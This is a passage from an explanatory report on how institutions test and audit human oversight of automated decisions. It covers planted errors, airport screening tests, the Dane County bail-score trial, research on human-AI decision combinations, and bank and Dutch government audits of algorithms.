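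Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that the method still serves its purpose, because two thirds of the images looked realistic. That seems fair for training and attention, but the 88 per cent figure is less reliable as a measurement, since a screener who spots a badly placed image may be noticing the software's mistake rather than the gun. A benefits office would have the same problem if its fictional claimants all had unusually tidy files.

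In a covert test, someone carries a real object through an airport checkpoint. From September to December 1986, the Federal Aviation Administration ran 2,419 such tests, mostly at major US airports. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that screeners detected the object in 80 per cent of them. Chance could have shifted this overall rate by only about 1.6 percentage points either way. But rates at individual major airports ranged from 34 to 99 per cent, so the overall rate was a poor guide to detection at any one airport.

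The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) took over screening after 2001. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) reports that local staff ran about 6,500 covert tests a year under the agency's main programme. In 2015 the TSA hired a contractor to repeat the tests at 40 airports, and screeners did worse than in the earlier local tests. The TSA suspected that screeners had recognised some of the local testers. Officials at 7 of the 10 airports GAO contacted said it was hard to find testers the screeners didn't know. One small airport used new recruits, members of the National Guard and FBI staff. The gap between the contractor's results and the local ones later narrowed, which the TSA attributed to closer contact with the airports about the findings.

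An airport can score high on projected images and lower in covert tests without either score being wrong. Projection tests whether the screener notices a weapon in a picture. In a covert test, a colleague may also have to search the bag and find the object. If screeners notice 88 per cent of weapons and searches find 90 per cent of those, the checkpoint stops about 79 per cent. Equipment can also fail. At a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives, a member quoted the Homeland Security inspector general's account of covert tests in 2015, which listed failures in technology and procedures along with human error. The objects used in one method may also be harder to detect than those used in the other, and staff may recognise a fake image or a familiar tester.

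Outsiders can't make the comparison for US airports. The TSA classifies its covert test results and treats its target for projected images as sensitive, and the results of the inspector general's own tests in 2015 were secret, according to DHS OIG (2015). Even the TSA lacked complete data. GAO found that nearly 14 per cent of airports sent headquarters no projection results in the 2013 financial year. At some airports, staff had switched the projection off for long periods because the software didn't work with new X-ray machines. GAO recommended that the TSA collect the missing results and has since recorded this as done.

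### Why reviewers miss rare errors

People miss things they are searching for more often when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Riz à Porta and colleagues attribute it to a shift in how readily people respond. On their account, a screener who almost never sees a weapon needs stronger evidence before she stops a bag. In signal detection terms, her threshold rises while her ability may stay the same.

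Planting errors makes them less rare, which is a good reason to do it but also makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose the benefits office improves its software until only 50 of 10,000 monthly decisions are wrong. If it plants 300 errors in one month to get a precise result, reviewers meet a wrong output about once in 29 cases instead of once in 200. They may become more suspicious, and the office would then measure how well they do when errors are seven times as common as usual.

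The distortion could be large. A reviewer with a d′ of 2 catches 16 per cent of errors at a very high threshold and 50 per cent at a medium one. If the extra errors led her to lower her threshold from very high to medium, her measured detection rate would roughly triple with no change in her ability. She would probably also change more correct payments, so the test could cause mistakes in real cases.

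The office could instead plant five errors a month. Reviewers would still see a wrong output only about once in 180 cases, but the office would need a year to collect 60 results and five years to collect 300. Planting more errors each month would give a more precise estimate, but it would measure how reviewers perform when errors are unusually common.

Airports avoid some of this difficulty by projecting images all the time, so the extra targets are part of screeners' normal conditions. The benefits office could also plant errors continuously, but it would then depend on them to keep reviewers alert. If staff switched off the tests, as they did at some US airports, detection might fall. The office should also keep the number of planted errors steady from year to year. If it doubles the number and the detection rate rises, it can't tell whether the reviewers have improved.

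### Deciding without the system

Planted errors show how often reviewers miss a mistake, but not always why. To find out, the office can give reviewers some files without the system's output and have them work out the payments themselves.

Suppose reviewers get 90 per cent of these files right on their own, but catch only 60 per cent of planted errors in files of the same kind. They know how to work out the payment, so the displayed answer or the pressure of the queue is probably stopping them. This would be consistent with automation bias. If they get only 60 per cent right on their own, they may lack training or information, and hiding the system's answer until they have given their own won't help much.

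The test can also reveal whether people are losing skills they rarely use. EDPS gives the example of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. The pilots relied on automated systems they didn't understand well enough, and they could not fly the aircraft properly by hand when those systems failed. A benefits officer has more time than a pilot, but if an office's staff haven't calculated a payment themselves for three years, there may still be nobody who can take over from the software.

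### Stopping the system

A stop drill measures how long it takes to halt the system after someone discovers a serious fault. At an agreed but unannounced time, the test team tells a reviewer that every payment she has seen that morning used the wrong rate. The team records when she raises the alarm, when it reaches someone with the authority to stop the system, when that person gives the order, and when the last letter goes out.

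The benefits office makes about 500 decisions in each eight-hour working day. If staff need three hours to find the right manager and another hour to halt the software, about 250 more decisions go out in the meantime. A drill may show that the stop button works and that most of the delay comes from a manager being in a meeting.

What should happen next is less obvious. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues (2025) report in *Challenges of Human Oversight* that a working group on job-matching software, part of a week-long seminar of researchers from several disciplines, found it hard to define a "safe state" for systems that don't operate in real time. A factory machine is usually safe once it stops, but people don't get paid if a benefits system stops. The safer course may then be to repeat last month's payments until the office has found the fault.

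The drill therefore has to include the manual fallback. If an officer needs half an hour to work out a payment by hand, 500 decisions a day require 250 hours of work, or the time of about 31 officers. An office with 10 officers can handle 160 cases a day, so its backlog grows by 340 every day. A drill can reveal this shortfall before a real failure, while there is time to decide whose cases come first. The team can run the manual process on copies of real files for a day while normal payments continue.

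### Following an override to the bank account

The benefits office also has to check that overrides take effect. Suppose a reviewer changes a payment from 400 to 500. That night, another program recalculates every payment from the original data and changes this one back to 400. Her screen still shows 500 and her override is in the log, but the claimant receives 400.

To detect this, the office can take 50 recent overrides and compare each one with the letter, the amount that reached the bank, and the following month's payment. It should also check with any agency that received the original figure. If all 50 are correct, then by the same approximation, up to about 6 per cent of overrides could still be failing. The sample should include different kinds of change, because a program might accept a higher payment but reject a cancelled debt.

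The office should also test instructions to the whole system, because they can fail in the same way. In Australia, 45 job seekers lost payments despite a pause on cancellations.

### What the EDPS recommends

In its self-assessment checklist of May 2026, the EDPS recommends regular "anomaly injections", its name for planted errors, and recording how accurately and how fast operators respond. It limits these tests to situations where they won't harm operators' performance or affect individuals. It also recommends occasionally testing operators' decisions without the system's support, and giving operators "stop-the-line" authority to halt the entire system without fear of reprisal.

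For workload, the checklist includes a maximum quota for each shift, no other tasks during oversight work, and breaks after high-stakes or distressing decisions. It gives no figure for the quota, but an office could use planted errors to set one. Reviewers might catch 80 per cent of them at 40 cases a day but only 55 per cent at 80 cases. If missed errors are expensive to correct, the higher quota would then cost claimants more than it saves the office in wages.

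The checklist also advises organisations to analyse a fixed share of their decision logs, for example 10 per cent, and to include both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. However, the precision of the result depends mainly on the number of cases checked. At 10 per cent, an office with 10,000 decisions would check 1,000, and if 50 were wrong, it could put the error rate between about 4 and 7 per cent. An office with 200 decisions would check 20, and a single error among them would be consistent with any rate from about 1 to 24 per cent, so the smaller office needs to check a much larger share. Someone also has to work out the right answer in each sampled case.

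Another limitation of sampling, discussed in the EDPS's 2025 paper, is that staff usually check the sample after the decisions have taken effect, and people outside the sample may never learn that the decisions about them were wrong. The EDPS suggests checking more of the cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. For the benefits office, that could mean checking more claimants with uneven earnings, but the office would then have to weight the results before estimating an overall error rate.

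The EDPS doesn't intend the checklist as a formal compliance test, and it sets no minimum detection rate or number of errors to plant.

Neither the checklist nor the seminar report by Langer and colleagues gives results from an institution that has planted errors among its reviewers' cases, so an office starting now can't learn from them whether 80 per cent is a good score. Airport results are a poor substitute, because finding a gun in a picture differs from working out a payment. The seminar's participants proposed measures, including performance with and without oversight and the time taken to resolve a problem, and they plan a software toolkit to make oversight testable.

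More institutions could publish what they find. EDPS describes a proposal by Johann Laux, a critic of the AI Act's wording on automation bias, that organisations share the results of empirical tests of their oversight. A fraud team may have good reason not to disclose which kinds of false claim its staff miss, just as airports don't disclose which weapons their screeners miss. But a finding that reviewers miss a third of the underpayments seems harder to exploit.

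### Objections to planting errors

Some people object that the office is deceiving its staff. Reviewers spend time on claimants who don't exist, and they may feel that their manager is trying to trap them. The office can reduce the deception by announcing the programme in advance and agreeing on its rules with staff representatives, so that only the timing and the planted cases stay secret. How managers use the scores matters even more. If they punish missed errors, reviewers will protect themselves by changing anything doubtful or by warning each other about files that look planted. Nervousness can also affect the results. GAO reports that the TSA changed its annual skills test for screeners, which is held away from the checkpoint, after staff said that parts of it made them anxious enough to perform worse.

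None of this removes the deception entirely. A reviewer may still worry about a fictional mother whose rent is overdue, so the team should leave out distressing details that the test doesn't need. But the office asks claimants to trust its reviewers with their income, and without some unannounced cases it would only know how those reviewers perform when they expect a test.

Planted cases could also harm real applicants. Sixty cases at five minutes each take five hours of reviewing time, which delays somebody's payment slightly. The risk is greater in recruitment, because applicants compete. If an employer plants a fictional candidate and a recruiter shortlists him, he may take the place of a real person. The employer would have to remove him before anyone draws up the shortlist, or run the test on a closed vacancy. It should never test a reviewer by giving a real applicant a wrong score,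 since a missed error would hurt someone who had no part in the test.

The hardest objection to answer is that a team can plant only the errors it has thought of. Reviewers may catch every duplicated wage and still miss a fault that nobody has imagined. A high score is evidence only about the kinds of error in the test, so an office shouldn't describe it as the detection rate for all errors.

The office can widen the range of errors by asking people outside the team to invent some. Welfare advisers, for example, see the office's mistakes from the claimant's side. The TSA does something similar with its "red team", which designs covert tests from current intelligence about threats. According to GAO, those tests vary so much between airports that their results are difficult to compare, whereas the TSA's main programme uses standard scenarios so that results can be compared. An office could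 plant the same types of error every year, and add new types whose results it reports separately.

Whoever runs the test should also take care when changing individual cases. When almost every screener detects a projected image, the TSA may replace it with a harder one. It also reviews images that many screeners miss, in case they are unrealistically difficult. These changes keep the test useful for practice, but they can lower the average score even when the screeners are as good as before.

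Unforeseen errors will turn up only in real decisions. If two officers rework 200 random cases a quarter and find that the system mishandles people who change employers mid-month, the team can add that fault to the next round of planted cases.

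## Testing the person and the system together

An office can plant errors to measure how many of a system's mistakes reviewers catch, but this doesn't show whether it would decide better without the system, or without the reviewers. To learn that, the office has to compare the decisions made by staff alone, by the system alone, and by staff who can see the system's output.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, distinguish two good results. Augmentation means that people with the system do better than people alone. Synergy means that they also do better than the system alone. An office deciding whether to buy a system needs to know whether it would produce augmentation. If the office already has the system and pays 30 reviewers to check it, it also needs to know how the system would do without them.

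### Why separate scores do not settle it

Suppose the invented benefits office tests the system and the officers separately on the same 10,000 decisions. The system gets 500 wrong, and officers working without it get 800 wrong. Both are wrong in 100 cases, so only the system is wrong in 400 and only the officers are wrong in 700. Suppose also that officers who see the system's output always either keep the answer they would have given alone or adopt the system's.

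That leaves 1,100 cases in which one answer is right and the other is wrong. Officers would make 100 wrong decisions if they always chose the right answer in these cases, and 1,200 if they always chose the wrong one. The separate scores are the same either way.

If the officers tossed a coin each time, they would decide 550 of the 1,100 cases correctly and make 650 wrong decisions in all. That is 150 fewer than officers make alone, so the system has helped them, but 150 more than the system makes alone. To beat the system, they would have to choose correctly in more than 700 of the 1,100 cases, or about 64 per cent.

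Even the figure of 800 may be wrong once the system is in use, because an officer who sees a proposed payment may stop calculating her own. Her error rate from working alone would then no longer apply.

### Ways to run the comparison

The office can show officers the system's output for a random selection of claims and withhold it for the rest. The two groups of claims will be alike on average, so any difference in errors beyond what chance would produce comes from the output. Whoever works out the right answers should not know which group a claim belongs to.

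The weakness of this design is that each officer handles both kinds of claim. If an officer learns from the output to look for duplicated wages, she will look for them in the other claims too, and the comparison will understate the benefit. The comparison will also miss any loss of skill that builds up over months, because that loss affects both groups of claims.

Giving the system to a randomly chosen half of the officers avoids most of this. But officers differ, and there are far fewer officers than claims. Suppose 20 officers have error rates with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With ten in each group, chance alone could put the groups' averages 2.6 points apart, however many claims each officer handles. That could hide a real improvement from 8 to 6 per cent. The office can reduce the problem by measuring everyone's error rate beforehand, pairing officers with similar rates,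 and randomly giving the system to one officer in each pair.

In a staged roll-out, offices start using the system in different months, and those still waiting serve as the comparison. If managers give the system to their best-run offices first, it will look better than it is. Choosing the order at random prevents that, but the early offices will have had more practice by the time the later ones join. Once every office has the system, no comparison group remains.

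A before-and-after comparison is the cheapest design and the easiest to misread, because other changes can affect the result. Suppose errors fall from 8 to 6 per cent after an office introduces the system, but also fall from 8 to 6.5 per cent over the same months in a neighbouring office without it, perhaps because a new form is clearer. The system then probably accounts for only half a percentage point of the drop. HM Revenue & Customs had this difficulty with Child Benefit because it moved the payroll check and changed the data matching in the same rollout.

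*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) lists other approaches for places that have never run an experiment. Researchers can compare people just above and just below the score at which a recommendation changes, although the result may hold only for people near that score. They can also study courts that assign cases to strict and lenient judges more or less by chance.

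### The bail trial in Dane County

After an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge holds a short first hearing. The judge can give the person a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court, or require cash bail, a deposit the person must pay to go free. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses the person's criminal record and age to score three risks: missing a court date, a new crime, and a new violent crime. A formula combines the scores with local considerations and recommends a signature bond or cash bail.

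Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe what they believe was the first randomised trial of how such scores affect judges' decisions. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, clerks calculated the PSA for every case but gave the judge a printout of the scores and the recommendation only if the case number ended in an even digit. A court employee assigned the numbers in sequence and nobody else knew which was next, so prosecutors could not choose which group a case went into.

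In both groups, the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. Lawyers sometimes added details, such as whether the person had a job or family in the area. The published analyses cover 1,891 people, with one hearing each.

| | Without the printout | With the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, as the PSA recommended | 510 | 543 |
| Signature bond, against the recommendation | 195 | 162 |
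| Cash bail, as the PSA recommended | 149 | 173 |
| Cash bail, against the recommendation | 89 | 70 |
| Total | 943 | 948 |
| Share of decisions against the recommendation | 30% | 24% |

The judge went against the PSA less often after seeing the printout, so the printout had some influence. But the changes went in both directions, and 705 people in each group received a signature bond. The table can't show whether the decisions improved, since a judge might also agree more often with a tool that is wrong.

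### How to compare mistakes nobody can count

The journal version of the paper, by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), treats two kinds of decision as mistakes. One is giving a signature bond to someone the police then arrest for a new crime. The other is needless bail, which means requiring cash bail from someone who would not have been arrested again on a signature bond. Researchers can count the first kind but not the second, because nobody knows how the people who got cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond, a difficulty known as the selective labels problem.

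Random assignment offers a way round it. The calculation below uses the counts for new crimes that Imai and colleagues published in 2020.

| | Without the printout | With the printout | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new arrest | 211 (22.38%) | 202 (21.31%) | −1.07 points |
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 494 (52.39%) | 503 (53.06%) | +0.67 points |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.24%) | 243 (25.63%) | +0.39 points |

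Suppose that 70 per cent of these people would have had no new arrest on a signature bond. Because the clerks in effect split the cases at random, the share should be about the same in both groups. Without the printout, 52.39 per cent of people got a signature bond and had no new arrest, so the rest of the 70 per cent, or 17.61 per cent of people, must have got needless bail. With the printout, the needless bail figure is 16.94 per cent, 0.67 points lower.

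The 70 per cent was a guess, but the guess doesn't matter. If the true share were 65 per cent, needless bail would be 12.61 per cent without the printout and 11.94 per cent with it, and the difference would still be 0.67 points. The researchers can therefore calculate how the total number of mistakes changed without knowing how many there were:

**change in wrong decisions = change in signature bonds followed by a new arrest − change in signature bonds with no new arrest**

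Here the result is −1.07 − 0.67, a fall of 1.74 percentage points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 9 points fewer mistakes to 5.5 points more. Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data, adjusted for differences between the people in the two groups, and also found no significant change. The printout may still have had an effect, since a trial of 1,891 people could easily miss a change of two or three points.

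The method assumes that the printout affects people only through the judge's decision. If a judge told a defendant that his score was high, and the warning made him more careful, the method would attribute the improvement to better decisions by the judge. The method also classifies every decision as right or wrong by what would have happened on a signature bond. If someone would have been arrested again whatever the judge did, cash bail counts as correct even though it didn't prevent the arrest.

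### What the score would have done alone

The PSA never decided a case in the trial, but the clerks calculated its recommendation in every case, so the researchers know what it would have decided. When the judge and the PSA agreed, they were both right or both wrong, so any difference in their performance comes from the cases where they disagreed.

In the group without the printout, the judge gave a signature bond in 195 cases where the PSA recommended cash bail, and the court knows whether those people were arrested again. If, for illustration, 60 of them were, the judge was right in 135 cases and wrong in 60. The PSA would have been wrong in those 135 cases, so it would have made 75 more mistakes than the judge.

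In another 89 cases, the judge set cash bail although the PSA recommended a signature bond, and nobody knows how these people would have behaved on a signature bond. If none of them would have had a new arrest, the PSA was right in all 89 cases, and overall it would have made 14 fewer mistakes than the judge. If all of them would have had one, it would have made 164 more. The true difference is somewhere in that range, which the researchers narrow with data from the other group, which had only 70 such cases.

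They found that the PSA alone would have imposed substantially more needless bail than the judge. Whether this makes it worse overall depends on how much harm needless bail does compared with a new crime. For new crimes of any kind, the analysis favours the judge if one needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as one signature bond followed by a new arrest. At lower weights the result is unclear, and the analysis does not favour the PSA at any weight they tried, from 0.01 to 100. If the two mistakes count equally, this finding does not quite support the paper's summary, which says that replacing the judge with an algorithm gives worse results. The case for the judge is clearer for new violent crimes, where Ben-Michael and colleagues report in the 2024 version that the judge does better at any weight from 0.35 upwards.

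The same data can be used to test a system that did not exist during the trial. The researchers gave Llama 3, a language model that Meta released in 2024, the facts the PSA uses and asked it to decide each case. It would also have imposed needless bail much more often than the judge. Newer models might do better, and anyone with the data could check this without another trial.

The researchers also looked for the kinds of cases where the printout helped. They found it worth showing only when a person had fairly high scores for both missing court and committing a new crime, as well as a warning for violence. Showing it in just those cases would have reduced wrong decisions by only about one percentage point.

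All these results are provisional because they cover only about 40 per cent of the trial's cases. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the trial's final report for the county.

### What other experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with an AI system did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, which is called augmentation. But they did worse than the better of the person or the system alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, so there was no synergy on average. The officers who tossed a coin also showed augmentation without synergy.

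When people were better than the system, the combination tended to beat both, but when the system was better, adding a person tended to make the results worse. The combination also did worse on tasks that involved choosing between options, as most officers and judges do, than on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image.

Those experiments used systems several years old, so the averages are a poor guide to what a current model would add. The difference between strong and weak systems is more worrying. Team A's review began to add errors once the software improved, and the difference suggests that this may be common where reviewers have no information or skills that the system lacks.

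Experiments reported in 2025 were not much more encouraging. In the Joint Research Centre's study of hiring and lending, most professionals would have earned more by always taking the AI's advice. MIT IDE's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (2025) is an interview with Alex Moehring, a researcher who gave AI to fact-checkers and radiologists and got disappointing results in both cases.

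An institution might also keep people involved because staff are more willing to use a system they can correct. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) tested this in an online experiment with 292 participants. For each prediction, participants chose between a recommendation from an algorithm and one from another participant who was equally accurate. Some had to accept the recommendation they chose, while others could adjust it.

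Participants chose the algorithm 66 per cent of the time. The option to adjust its recommendations raised this by 7 percentage points but made the final predictions less accurate. Sele and Chugunova found that people were less likely to intervene when the recommendation was among the least accurate. If reviewers at the benefits office behaved like this, they would change a larger share of correct payments than of incorrect ones, and the office would be better off without their changes.

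Greater use of the algorithm did not improve accuracy in this experiment, because the alternative was just as accurate. It could improve accuracy in an office where the system is better than the staff. Suppose officers alone are wrong 20 per cent of the time and the system is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If officers use the system in 66 per cent of cases and can't change its answers, 13.4 per cent of all decisions are wrong. If letting them change its answers raises use to 73 per cent, the office still makes fewer errors overall as long as the error rate in the cases where they use the system stays below about 11 per cent, which allows only about one extra mistake in every 100 of those cases.

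Sele and Chugunova say in a summary of their study that the balance depends on how reliable the system is, how expert the person is, and whether she can see and understand the information behind the recommendation.

### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, uses findings like these to criticise the laws themselves. By human oversight he means a person's judgment about a single output, which is narrower than the definition Gaube and colleagues use. His argument runs as follows:

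1. Policies that require human oversight assume that people can correct an algorithm's mistakes.
2. Most of the evidence suggests that people can't do this reliably.
3. The policies therefore make flawed algorithms look safe, and shift the blame for harm onto frontline staff.
4. Institutions should therefore have to show that oversight works before they use an algorithm.

For the first premise, Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other texts. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress human discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement. Many fit his description. For example, the developer of COMPAS, a tool American courts use to predict reoffending, acknowledges that the tool can make mistakes and says staff should override it where appropriate. But the 41 are not a representative sample, and ten of them concern just two controversial kinds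 of American risk tool. Some newer guidance also assumes less. The Dutch data protection authority's draft and the EDPS checklist both recommend planting errors.

A lot of evidence supports the second premise. In the studies Green cites, people often reject good advice and follow bad advice, explanations can make them trust wrong recommendations more, and training reduces automation bias without removing it. When police in London used live facial recognition, they judged its matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. In several American jurisdictions, judges often overrode recommendations to release people and detained them.

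In Dane County, however, the judge was more lenient than the tool, and the analysis never favoured the tool. An override can therefore make a decision better or worse, depending on who overrides what. Like Sterz and colleagues, Green sees an irony in asking staff to oversee a system that their employer adopted to outperform them. He adds that judging a prediction is harder than making one. This argument is convincing when the person and the algorithm work from the same information, but less so when the person can look at something the algorithm got wrong or never had.

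A child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is the best-known example. When someone reports possible neglect or abuse, staff decide whether to investigate. A tool helps them by predicting whether the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a period when some of the tool's inputs were miscalculated, so staff saw wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, this was because they had enough freedom to look up the family's history in the county's records, where the data were correct.

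This evidence is valuable because it comes from staff doing their ordinary work, with errors nobody had planted. But a score counted as wrong if it differed from the one the tool should have produced, so the comparison doesn't show whether staff made the right decision about each child, or whether they decided better with the tool than they would have without it. Green acknowledges the finding and sets it against other evidence that algorithmic errors make experts' judgments worse. The second premise is a reasonable starting assumption, but it might not apply to an office whose reviewers have good independent information.

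Two cases support the third premise. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because a score is useless if it changes no sentences, and the court's worries about errors and bias remain if it does change some.

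In the other case, Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, but according to Green, the chief himself had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The investigators could have been more careful, but they had not chosen the system.

These cases show institutions using human oversight as a defence, but not how often this happens or whether the agencies would have given up the tools without an oversight rule. Agencies can also adopt faulty systems with very little human checking, and without a rule they might do so more often. Green himself does not want algorithms to decide without human oversight.

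Instead, Green proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all, and then provide evidence that people can oversee it and make better decisions with it. Developers would start with laboratory experiments on members of the public, then run experiments with the staff who would use the system, and keep monitoring after launch. The agency would publish its case, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Green wants some uses, such as police facial recognition, banned however well the oversight works.

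One objection is that the proposal puts the burden of proof on only one side. Until the agency has its evidence, people decide alone, although nobody may have tested them either. Suppose officers are wrong 8 per cent of the time alone and would be wrong 6.5 per cent of the time with the system. At 10,000 decisions a month, a year's delay would mean 1,800 more wrong decisions. If the combination were worse, the delay would prevent errors instead, but the agency can't know which is true without a test.

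A small randomised trial on real cases would be a sensible compromise, because it would limit the number of people exposed to an unproven system while including the workloads and managers that laboratory experiments leave out. The benefits office could get results in weeks, because an officer can work out the right payment from the law. A court would need much longer. Dane County, for example, assigned cases for 30 months and planned to follow each person for two years.

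### Reasons to involve a person besides accuracy

Correcting errors is only one reason to involve a person. The law paper *Humans in the Loop* identifies nine roles, including protecting the dignity of the people affected and taking responsibility for the decision. Imai and colleagues also name human agency and accountability among the reasons people still make important decisions even where research has exposed their weaknesses. In a talk on the Dane County trial, Imai (2025) says we may want to hold "someone, rather than something, accountable".

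This argument is a good reply to anyone who would remove the reviewer because she doesn't improve accuracy. A woman who loses her benefit may reasonably want to explain her situation to someone who can respond, even if that person is no more accurate than the software. But the argument doesn't justify a law that requires a reviewer in order to prevent errors, and an institution that keeps a reviewer for other purposes should check that she serves them.

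To test contestability, the office can follow 50 complaints and count how many reached someone who read the file and had the power to change the result. To test accountability, it can ask what the person who signed a decision could control. If she has two minutes per case and can't see how the system reached its answer, naming her as responsible mostly protects the managers who set those conditions. Dignity is harder to measure, though the office could ask claimants whether they had a chance to give their side and whether anyone addressed it.

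These purposes may not require someone to review every decision. Suppose reviewers at the benefits office cause 100 more wrong payments a month than they prevent. The office could stop routine review and have the same staff speak to every claimant who disputes a decision. But some people who need help would never ask for it, a problem Green warns about with rights that apply only on request. The office would therefore also have to contact claimants who face a large loss.

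## How oversight is audited, and what a failed test should lead to

The invented benefits office could run every test described so far on its own, but it would then choose how hard the tests were and who saw the results. In an audit, someone independent of the people responsible for the work compares it with stated criteria and reports a finding.

### Four kinds of examination

People use the word "audit" loosely for several arrangements, which give the examiner different powers and the result different readers.

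| | Who does it | Access | Criteria | Who reads the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The team that runs the system | Everything the team has | A checklist, often one it chose | The team and its managers |
| Internal validation | Experts in the institution who did not build the system | Usually code, data and staff | The system's purpose and the institution's own policy | Senior managers, and a regulator if it asks |
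| External audit | A public audit office or a hired firm | Whatever its legal powers or contract allow | A published framework, a law or a contract | Parliament and the public, or the client |
| Regulator's inspection | Officials who enforce a law | Whatever the law lets them demand | That law | The institution, and often the public |

A self-assessment is not strictly an audit, because the examiner is not independent. It can still be useful, since the people who run a system often know where it is weak. Internal validators have nearly as much access to the system as those people do, but they work for the institution they examine. A hired firm's independence is also limited if it hopes for more business from its client.

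These labels don't show whether the examiner tested any decisions. The Dutch inspectors who examined OxRec recalculated its scores, but another inspectorate might only have asked to see the manual.

### Independent validation in banks

American banks have some of the longest experience with independent validation, partly because a bad credit model costs the bank money. Their regulators issued guidance on examining credit-scoring models in 1997 and broader guidance on "model risk" in 2011. Banks and their service providers relied heavily on the 2011 guidance, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026.

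The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the idea of "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. They need expertise, independence, and enough standing in the organisation for others to act on what they find. Suppose an analyst at the benefits office notices that the specification uses the latest month's earnings, but the manager who approved it also decides on her promotion. The analyst has the expertise but lacks the independence, and may also lack the standing.

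Validators examine whether a model's design makes sense, compare its outputs with what happened, and monitor whether it keeps working as customers and markets change. One way to compare outputs with outcomes is back-testing, in which a bank checks predictions from an earlier period against the results. Suppose a model gave each of 2,000 borrowers a 3 per cent chance of default. The bank expected 60 defaults, but 84 borrowers defaulted. If the model were right and borrowers defaulted independently, there would be 84 or more defaults less than once in 500 times. But one factory closure could account for 20 of the defaults, so the validator has to check for a shared cause like this before deciding whether to adjust the model.

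The 2011 guidance expected banks to review each model at least once a year. Under the 2026 version, the timing depends on things like the model's purpose, how often it changes and what data are available. Banks generally validate a model before first using it, but a bank with an urgent need may start sooner if it limits the model's use or monitors the model more closely. Internal auditors then examine whether the validators work rigorously, generally without repeating the validation. A bank is still expected to check whether a purchased model's outputs are accurate, even if the supplier keeps the code secret.

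The guidance in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank for departing from it. Regulators can still act if poor management of models leads to illegal or unsafe practices. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes rule-based software, such as the benefits office's payment calculator, and generative AI, such as the language model Nevada chose for unemployment appeals. The regulators do plan to ask banks for information about their use of AI.

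It also covers only models, not the staff who check them, so a bank could follow all of it without measuring how many of a model's errors its loan officers catch.

### Dutch audits of government algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit examines how the Dutch central government spends money and manages its work. The government had no list of basic requirements for algorithms, so in 2021 the court drew one up in consultation with government organisations. For *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), it then used a risk analysis to select nine algorithms from nine organisations and assessed them against the list. Three met all the requirements.

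The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) describes how the six fell short. The police did not check their crime-forecasting system for bias. The office responsible for identity data had outsourced an algorithm that judges passport photographs and could not independently verify that it judged them correctly. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. Some of the nine algorithms were simple, but the full Dutch report, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst*, warns that simple algorithms can affect people just as much as complicated ones.

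Those findings are about control, and the court's summary gives no error rate for any of the nine. For example, the system that decides whether people are medically fit to drive met every requirement, but that result doesn't show how many fit drivers it turned away. An organisation that failed may have been making correct decisions without being able to prove it.

In a wider review in October 2024, the court asked 70 organisations about AI, and they reported 433 systems that they were using or had used, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*. Around half of the systems had no proper risk assessment, and only 5 per cent were in the public register, Dutch News' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports. The total is self-reported, so it leaves out any system the organisations forgot or didn't regard as AI.

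The court also examines individual algorithms in its yearly audit of the ministries. It had been examining three a year, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). Its audit for 2025 covered iTrechter, which the police use to match profiles against data from sensors such as number-plate cameras. According to the court's answers to questions from parliament, in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), the police had not carried out a data protection impact assessment or taken any measures against indirect discrimination. Every profile had a clear purpose, but for about half of those examined the police had not explicitly justified their need for the personal data.

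Members of parliament also asked how the court had checked the technical working of the cameras against privacy law. The court replied that it had examined only how the police managed the risks of iTrechter itself. Such an audit can find a missing safeguard, but it can't show how many drivers the system wrongly singled out.

### New York's audit of an enforcement office

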